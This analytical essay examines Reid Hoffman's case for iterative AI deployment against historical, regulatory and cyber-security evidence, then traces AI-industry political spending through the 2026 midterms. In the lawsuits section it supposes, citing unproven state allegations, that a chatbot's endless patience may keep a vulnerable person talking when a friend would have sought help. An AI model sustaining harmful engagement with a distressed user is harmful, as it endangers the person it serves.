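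The history of the car therefore supports releasing a new technology early more than it supports leaving its makers to correct the faults. Government acted on observed harm, as Hoffman recommends, but decades late. His method does not specify how much evidence should trigger a rule or how quickly the rule should follow, and companies that profit from delay have an incentive to keep asking for more evidence.

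The system Congress eventually created is fairly close to what Hoffman wants for AI. American carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall, but no official has to approve each model before it goes on sale. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) calls the system an example of "agile governance" that can support both safety and innovation. Unlike public tests of AI models, however, the auto standards are binding.

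Driverless cars are the best recent argument for haste. R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* argues that they are now far safer than human drivers, and that excessive caution creates an "invisible graveyard" of people whom an earlier launch would have saved. Hoffman, who has invested in driverless trucks, makes a similar argument. Delay does real harm, but companies in California needed state permits to test and operate these cars, and usually began with a safety driver on board, so the cars' good record does not show that the permits were unnecessary.

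### Free services and the harms of social media

Hoffman and Beato reject the view that technology companies simply extract data from their users. They call services such as LinkedIn a "private commons", which the book-summary service Shortform explains as privately run platforms that become more valuable as more people contribute. Users pay little or nothing and often get more than they give up.

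That can be true even if the terms are unfair. Suppose a search engine is worth $500 a year to a user and earns $200 by showing them advertisements. Both sides gain. But a competitor might have offered the same service with half the advertisements, and one cannot tell from the user's gain whether a monopoly prevented this. The word "commons" also suggests that users have some say in running the service, but the owner of a private platform can change its rules or sell it.

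*Superagency* gives cheerful examples but passes over social media, where companies also released products early and learned from their use, but often used what they learned to hold people's attention. The faults a company corrects depend on what it is trying to maximize, so social media is a serious counterexample to the idea that innovation brings safety.

Hoffman addressed the problem when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, interviewed him in *The Future of Work Is Here* (2026). He accepted that social networks had real problems but offered LinkedIn as evidence that a company could avoid them. He also argued that banning American networks would leave people with Chinese ones, which the United States could not shape. LinkedIn shows that a better design is possible, but not that the companies behind other networks would choose it without pressure. It makes money from recruiters and subscriptions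 as well as advertising, and people use it to look for work. Hoffman's point about China is an argument against a ban, but most critics of social media want rules.

### Who benefits and who decides

In an interview for Keen On America, Andrew Keen asked Beato whether AI would benefit society broadly or mainly billionaires such as Hoffman. The introduction to the book mentions the fear that a small elite will capture the gains. The book's main answer is to give billions of people hands-on access to AI. Access would spread the benefits of using AI, but not ownership of the companies or control over what they build.

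Kirkus Reviews accuses *Superagency* of trying to persuade readers that regulating the AI industry is undemocratic. The book compares AI regulation with laws against robbery, which reduce the risk of a mugging without eliminating it, and Kirkus objects that the two fields are too different. The comparison also does little to support the book's case, since hardly anyone would repeal robbery laws because they are imperfect.

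*Superagency* would reply that letting people try AI for themselves is more democratic than letting a few officials decide for them. This works reasonably well when the user bears the risk, but badly when the risk falls on somebody else, such as a hospital patient during a cyberattack, who never chose the product and cannot reject it by closing an account. Hoffman admitted to Newsom that small groups of people would build technologies that affect all of humanity. He thought a global vote was unworkable and wanted the builders to explain themselves, listen to criticism and adjust. That would be better than secrecy, but the builders would still make the decision.

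### Why Hoffman wants America to lead

Hoffman argues that a country can shape AI only by building it. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that if AI was a football match between America and China, the European Union was trying to be the referee, and "the referee never wins". The Chinese model DeepSeek strengthened his view. Khan took it as a warning about too little competition in America, but Hoffman told Goldman that it showed how strong China's talent was and that, as far as he understood, its developers had needed access to ChatGPT to train it.

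In Semafor's *Reid Hoffman says AI is going to be blamed* (2026), Hoffman warned countries against becoming "the Poland of the Industrial Revolution" when they could be its England. The comparison is poor. Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided Poland among themselves by 1795, so Poles could not choose their own industrial policy. England limited child labour in textile mills from 1833, while still the world's leading industrial power. Hoffman is right that a country without an AI industry has less influence over AI, but England's example suggests that a leader can regulate early without losing its lead.

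### How his position changed in 2025 and 2026

Hoffman was less hostile to regulation than some reviews of the book imply. The week the book came out, he praised Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which pressed the leading laboratories to plan for security and test their models for dangerous behaviour. He wanted government to concentrate first on terrorists, criminals and rogue states. He also urged caution about publishing model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has them can retrain the model to help with an anthrax attack. This is an important limit on iterative deployment, because a company can correct a chatbot on its own computers but cannot recall weights that others have copied.

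In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*), meaning that it was using fear to get rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said that some other laboratories "clearly disregard safety and societal impact" (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). His firm had invested in Anthropic, and he was a director of Microsoft, which he also praised. But he was defending the only major laboratory to have backed SB 53, a California law that requires leading AI developers to be more open about their work. He also conceded that some laboratories could not be relied on to deploy AI carefully, which weakens the case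 for leaving deployment decisions to them.

By June 2026 Hoffman was praising SB 53 itself, telling Newsom that the law was smart because it began with gathering data and monitoring what was happening. He was Newsom's guest, and Newsom had championed the law, so he had some reason to be polite, but his praise is consistent with *Superagency*. SB 53 goes further than voluntary testing because developers have to comply, but it stops well short of requiring approval for each model.

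Hoffman still opposed a pause. He argued that if responsible developers stop and irresponsible ones continue, the irresponsible ones will build the AI that everyone ends up with. This objection is strong against a voluntary pause, weaker against a law that binds every American developer, and weaker still against an international agreement that governments can verify. Hoffman can fairly ask, though, how anyone would get China to sign such an agreement.

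Hoffman told Newsom that AI accounted for something like 5% of recent graduates' trouble finding work, and certainly not 30% or 50%. He mostly blamed tariffs, uncertainty and overhiring during the pandemic. He gave no calculation, so the figure is a guess. He also acknowledged that Meta had laid people off to free money for computing, which is an effect of AI even if no model took over their work. A proper estimate would compare hiring in jobs that AI can do with hiring in similar jobs that it cannot, at companies facing the same tariffs. The figure describes the present, and Hoffman expects AI to transform many jobs within a few years. He thinks technology companies might need only half their current engineers.

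In the interview, Hoffman went furthest beyond the book when he discussed money. He suggested that a country with a successful AI industry could put an extra tax on companies whose profit per employee exceeded a threshold, and spend the proceeds on everyone else. He offered this as an illustration and did not set a rate. If the threshold were $1 million, for example, a company with 5,000 employees and $10 billion in profit would have $5 billion above it, and a 10% surcharge would raise $500 million. The tax would address part of the complaint about concentrated wealth by redistributing income, but it would leave the companies' power over AI largely intact. It would also hit profitable companies that owe little to AI, and miss a large retailer that used AI heavily but still employed hundreds of thousands of people.

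### Cyberattacks and the time needed to fix things

In July 2026 Hoffman published the essay *Asymmetric Cyber Warfare is Here*. Its subtitle says that AI helps attackers before it helps defenders, and that the dangerous years in between "have already begun". CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reported on an open letter with more than 100 signatories, which similarly warned that hospitals and companies could soon be at risk.

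This is the most serious qualification to the book's argument. If attackers benefit first, innovation reduces safety before it improves it, and people can suffer irreversible harm in the meantime. Hoffman has not concluded that developers should slow down. On December 7, he predicted a "cyber hurricane" in 2027 and said that slowing down does not make anyone better at predicting the future (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Reid Hoffman predicts a 'cyber hurricane' next year*). He wanted developers to put more computing power into defence.

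Slowing down could still give defenders time to fix weaknesses they already know about. Hoffman said at the same event that the encryption built into chips would be especially slow to replace. He also mentioned an October attack that overheated supermarket refrigerators across France. France blamed a unit linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denied it. Hoffman thought the attackers had probably used models with public weights and no safety limits, but said he had no inside information. If he is right, the attack supports his earlier caution about publishing weights. Someone would also have to make sure his remedy is carried out, because developers will not necessarily put enough computing power into defending hospitals that cannot pay for it.

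### Lawsuits and withheld models

In January 2025 Hoffman said AI could relieve social isolation because it is "infinitely patient" (Liedtke, 2025, *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience*). Several states have since sued OpenAI over harms they attribute to ChatGPT. That patience may contribute to these harms, since a chatbot that never tires can keep a vulnerable person talking when a friend would have gone for help.

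The lawsuits show that the public can demand correction after a release without waiting for the next version. Their claims that OpenAI caused the harms are still unproven allegations. Even if the plaintiffs proved them, that would not establish that more testing before release would have prevented the harm. Some effects of a chatbot may appear only after weeks of conversation with someone in distress, which supports Hoffman's view that developers have to learn from use. But users suffer the harms that developers learn from, and most users did not know they were part of that process.

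Developers have held back some models, which tests the other half of his argument. Hoffman told Newsom that OpenAI kept GPT-4 private for about six months while it considered whether the model was safe enough. Hoffman, who was on the board, thought it was and got permission to show it to his partners at Greylock. OpenAI, which coined the term "iterative deployment", therefore did a good deal of checking before releasing GPT-4 to the public. In the same interview, Newsom raised Anthropic's decision to pull back its Mythos model in 2026.

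Both decisions fit Hoffman's claim that a flexible developer can change pace when the evidence warrants it. They fit less well with his hope of finding faults by giving billions of people access, because the developers judged that some faults were better found in private. The case does not prove that holding Mythos back prevented an attack, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released it widely. It also does not show what a less cautious company would do with an equally capable model, which the company would be free to release under permissionless innovation.

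## Tech money in Democratic campaigns and the objections to it

Legislators will decide how much freedom AI companies keep, so donors who care about that freedom also care who gets elected. Hoffman advises Democrats to stop making enemies of rich industries. In *The Future of Work Is Here*, he told Newsom that Democrats tend to "fight all the wealthy power" and that "you need capital on your side too".

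Hoffman gave cryptocurrency as an example. He said Democrats talked as if they wanted to destroy the industry, so its investors voted and spent money against the party. He would have encouraged useful applications such as cheaper payments, while acting against its use by terrorists and extortionists. With AI, he wants Democrats to recruit rich people who accept higher taxes on the industry and have them oppose those who would keep everything. A year earlier, he had given a less tactical reason. Lichtenberg reported him as saying that Silicon Valley believes humanity advances through technologies that reach huge numbers of people, and that companies are the main way to build them.

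The tactical advice is realistic about how an industry behaves under threat. But those who give it concede much of what progressives allege, because they are asking a party to consider an industry's power to fund the party's opponents when deciding how to regulate that industry.

### The progressive answer

Progressives think Democrats who rely on wealthy donors will consider a narrower range of policies. Hoffman, for example, told Newsom that he supports progressive taxation, but he opposed the billionaire tax that a health care workers' union had proposed in California. A party that depends on donors like him may propose only the taxes they find acceptable. This effect is as hard to observe as the start-ups that investors say strict merger policy prevents, since a bill that nobody introduces leaves no vote to examine.

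Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that heavy spending affects who can afford to run, what candidates promise and what they do in office. It counts more than $180 million given by AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. Sanders, who had rebuked Hoffman over Khan in 2024, wants Democrats to refuse super PAC money, especially from AI-linked groups. He has introduced a bill to abolish super PACs, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

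Polls support the claim that voters want limits on the industry. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 88% of Democrats wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development, as did 79% of Republicans and independents. But these questions are broad. Lobbyists do much of their work on details, such as whether a company should report an accident within three days or fifteen, and someone who wants rules may have no view on those.

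### Ron Conway, from Fairshake to Leading the Future

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, supports friendly candidates in both parties and attacks critics. Conway had given it $500,000 by August 2024, when it announced it would spend $12 million to support Bernie Moreno, the Republican challenging Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Brown, a Democrat, chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was wary of cryptocurrency.

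Conway was due to meet Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, the next day to discuss Democrats' views on the subject. He emailed his allies, "How shortsighted and stupid can you possibly be?" He told them he was finished with the group. Politico reported the email, and *Tech billionaire Ron Conway blindsided by crypto allies* (Gerut, 2024) quoted it.

The email is better evidence of access than a list of donations, because it shows that Conway could expect to discuss an industry's concerns in person with the most powerful senator in the country. He disagreed with Fairshake mostly about method, because he wanted to persuade Democrats while Fairshake was trying to replace one.

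A year later, Conway was working with some of the same people again. Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* that he was helping to fund Leading the Future, a new network launched by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Another backer was Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir and a confidant of Elon Musk. One of the network's two leaders, Josh Vlasto, had been Schumer's press secretary and then Fairshake's spokesman.

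Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a political spending database, lists a $500,000 contribution from Conway in October 2025. That was small compared with the $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and the $25 million that Brockman and his wife gave between them. Transformer's *Think Big*, a page in another spending tracker, shows that Conway's money went to the network's Democratic arm.

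Conway gave far more to the party itself. Follow the Crypto's *Ron Conway* lists about $2 million in 2025 to the main super PAC for House Democrats and $578,200 to the party's House campaign committee. Still, a gift to the Democratic arm frees the network's other donors to spend more on Republicans. In 2026 the network spent about $5 million on a Republican in a competitive Senate race in South Carolina, similar to the spending that had enraged Conway in Ohio.

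Conway's clearest role in an AI policy fight was over California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to test the largest models for dangers such as helping to make biological weapons, and made them liable for damage if they had not taken reasonable care. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) names Conway among the investors who fought the bill, alongside Meta and OpenAI. Conway owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, according to Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Hoffman praised his "leadership".

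A consultant who had worked for Wiener said that angering tech donors before a presidential run was "a scary thing". But Newsom had other reasons for the veto. AI companies pay a lot of tax in California, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed the bill. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a less strict bill by Wiener. Conway had given $100,000 to a Newsom fundraising committee in June 2025, between the two decisions. The timing fits a reward for the veto and a failed attempt to prevent the new law equally well.

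### How Leading the Future works

Citation Needed describes a network of four super PACs and a nonprofit:

- Leading the Future collects most of the large gifts and passes money to the others.
- Think Big spends on Democratic candidates.
- American Mission spends on Republican candidates.
- Building the Future, which began advertising in mid-October 2026, supports candidates who favour data centers.
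- Build American AI, the nonprofit, is a dark money group that campaigns on issues.

The network announced that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), while Citation Needed found $80.8 million in federal filings. Pledges or gifts to the nonprofit may explain the difference, but outsiders cannot check this.

The network mainly wants preemption, a federal law that would override state AI laws. Vlasto told CNBC that he wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework". A single rulebook would particularly help small companies, which can't afford lawyers in fifty states. Critics object that Congress hasn't passed a national standard, so overriding state laws first could leave AI companies with hardly any rules.

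CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) shows that the network supports some regulation. It backed the final version of New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for large AI developers, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated weaker reporting requirements and lower penalties. But it also spent about $8 million to keep Alex Bores, who had pushed for the stronger version as a state legislator, out of Congress. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that three Democrats the network endorsed in May, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, had all said AI needed regulation.

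Think Big had spent $18.8 million by December 1, 2026, more than two-fifths of it opposing Bores, according to Transformer's tracker. It spent between $1.1 million and $1.5 million each supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., Melissa Bean, Ben McAdams and Torres. The whole network spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats, according to Citation Needed. It spent nothing opposing Republicans. In April, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) urged five House Democrats to disavow the network because "Donald Trump's biggest backers" were funding it, and the spending record supports part of that complaint.

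### Hoffman's gifts in 2026

Neither Citation Needed's list nor Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* includes Hoffman among the donors to Leading the Future, though both include gifts as small as $100,000. He could have given to the nonprofit without disclosure, but there is no evidence that he did.

Hoffman gave mostly to help Democrats win Senate seats. The Texas Tribune (2026) found in federal filings that he gave $10 million in June to Lone Star Rising, the main super PAC supporting James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas. That was nearly 80% of what the group raised that quarter, and he had already given it $1.5 million. From 2016 until then, he had given roughly $77 million to candidates and committees.

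An earlier article in The Texas Tribune (2026) listed other Senate candidates Hoffman had supported, including Sherrod Brown, who was trying to return to the Senate. Hoffman thinks Democrats were wrong to attack cryptocurrency, yet he helped the candidate that industry most wanted to defeat. His giving therefore seems to follow his party more closely than his industry.

Talarico was an awkward recipient because he had promised to ban super PACs and tax billionaires. Jasmine Crockett, his primary opponent, attacked him for accepting such help. She also alluded to Hoffman's contacts with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, though an FBI review found no indication of wrongdoing by Hoffman. Talarico answered that he would not "unilaterally disarm" and that he welcomed billionaires who wanted to pay more tax and have less influence. A candidate can use rules he wants to change without contradicting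 himself, but a senator whose outside support came largely from one man would have reason to take his calls, including those about AI.

Two other large Democratic donors often appear in the same lists as Hoffman. John Doerr is a venture capitalist who invested early in Google and Amazon, and Stephen Mandel founded the hedge fund Lone Pine Capital. Neither is a listed donor to Leading the Future.

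### AI money in favour of regulation

Some AI money goes to groups that support stricter rules. Public First Action, a nonprofit led by the former congressman Brad Carson, opposes most attempts at preemption, though Carson told CNBC he could accept it as part of a comprehensive federal law. Anthropic gave the group $20 million on condition that it spend the money on public education and not on elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to an affiliated super PAC, and that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million.

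This side also uses dark money. In the second quarter of 2026, the nonprofit Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, its super PAC for Democrats. Anthropic's condition limits how Public First Action can use the grant, but a group that receives money for education can spend more of its other money on elections. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC backed by tech workers, campaigns against billionaires' attempts to buy elections and had about $400,000 in July.

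The two big networks fought hardest over Bores, in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and agreed with him on much of what Leading the Future disliked. Leading the Future may still have gained if other legislators noticed what happened to Bores. Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

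### The House Democrats' AI commission

In December 2025 Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, set up a commission to develop the party's AI policy. Its co-chairs were Ted Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee, with Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone as ex officio co-chairs. Sludge (2025) ranked them among the House Democrats with the deepest ties to the industry, citing their shareholdings, contributions and the bills they had supported. In *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, Goldstein (2026) found that they had received outsized support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors.

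The term "AI-linked" covers groups with opposing goals. Transformer's tracker shows no spending by Think Big for any of the five. Foushee's largest known support came from Public First, which wants stronger rules. The group spent $1.6 million on her primary, and she led by just over 1,000 votes before a recount, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). That money could well have decided the race, but it hardly supports the claim that opponents of regulation captured the commission.

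The case is stronger for two other members. The American Prospect (2025) reported that Gottheimer received significant funding from Fairshake. It also reported that Lofgren spoke candidly about the large donations she received from technology companies while resisting her party's attempt to regulate them in 2021.

In June 2026 the three co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected a bipartisan draft AI bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and that many civil society, labour and industry groups shared its doubts. This is some evidence against capture, since Vlasto was urgently calling for a national law. But delay also suits any company that would prefer no law. Lieu told the Miami Herald that the commission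 would propose its own framework by the end of the year, and its contents would be much better evidence about capture than the members' donor lists.

### The November 2026 results

Brown won his Senate race in November although the cryptocurrency industry had spent $64 million against him. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how the industry could still claim a good record. Fairshake said it had backed winners in about 92% of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

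Leading the Future had a similar record. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won their primaries, but it mostly avoided close races in the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Among candidates in such races, the network spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

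Hoffman had warned Democrats about what a rich industry could do to them. Brown's win shows that they can survive it, at least in a year good enough for Democrats to win both houses of Congress. In such a year, many of the Republicans the industry backed might have lost anyway, so the results do not prove that AI money repelled voters. Local ballot measures are more direct evidence of voters' mood. According to Stan, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 such measures.

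Although the super PACs lost the close races, their money may still have bought influence. Gifts in safe seats cannot change who wins, but the winners know who helped them. White thinks much of the super PACs' power came from legislators' fear of them, and that the results have weakened it.

### What would show that money changed a vote

A donation followed by a friendly vote is weak evidence that the money caused the vote, mainly because donors choose politicians who already agree with them. Conway gave $27,000 to Lofgren's joint fundraising committee in 2025, after she fought SB 1047. She also represents part of Silicon Valley, where technology companies employ many of her voters, so she might have opposed the bill even without donations from those companies.

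CNBC makes a similar leap when it presents a law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, as a result of Fairshake's spending in 2024. Republicans had won the presidency and both houses of Congress that year, and Trump wanted the law. It still needed some Democratic votes in the Senate. Fear of Fairshake may have produced them, but some Democrats supported the law because they thought stablecoins should have rules.

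Researchers have better evidence that money buys access. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, reports an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told each office, at random, either that the attendees were donors or only that they were constituents. Offices told to expect donors made senior officials available three to four times as often. Because the assignment was random, the donors' existing friendships cannot explain the difference. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any votes.

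The most convincing evidence of donor influence on AI policy would be a legislator who changed position after a gift or a threat, while similar colleagues who received neither did not. Emails and calendars could show what donors asked for, as Conway's email accidentally did. Researchers could also compare early drafts of the commission's framework with the final text and with submissions from companies, unions and consumer groups. If a strict provision disappeared after a donor objected and no other group had asked for the change, progressives would have evidence of influence that contribution totals cannot provide.
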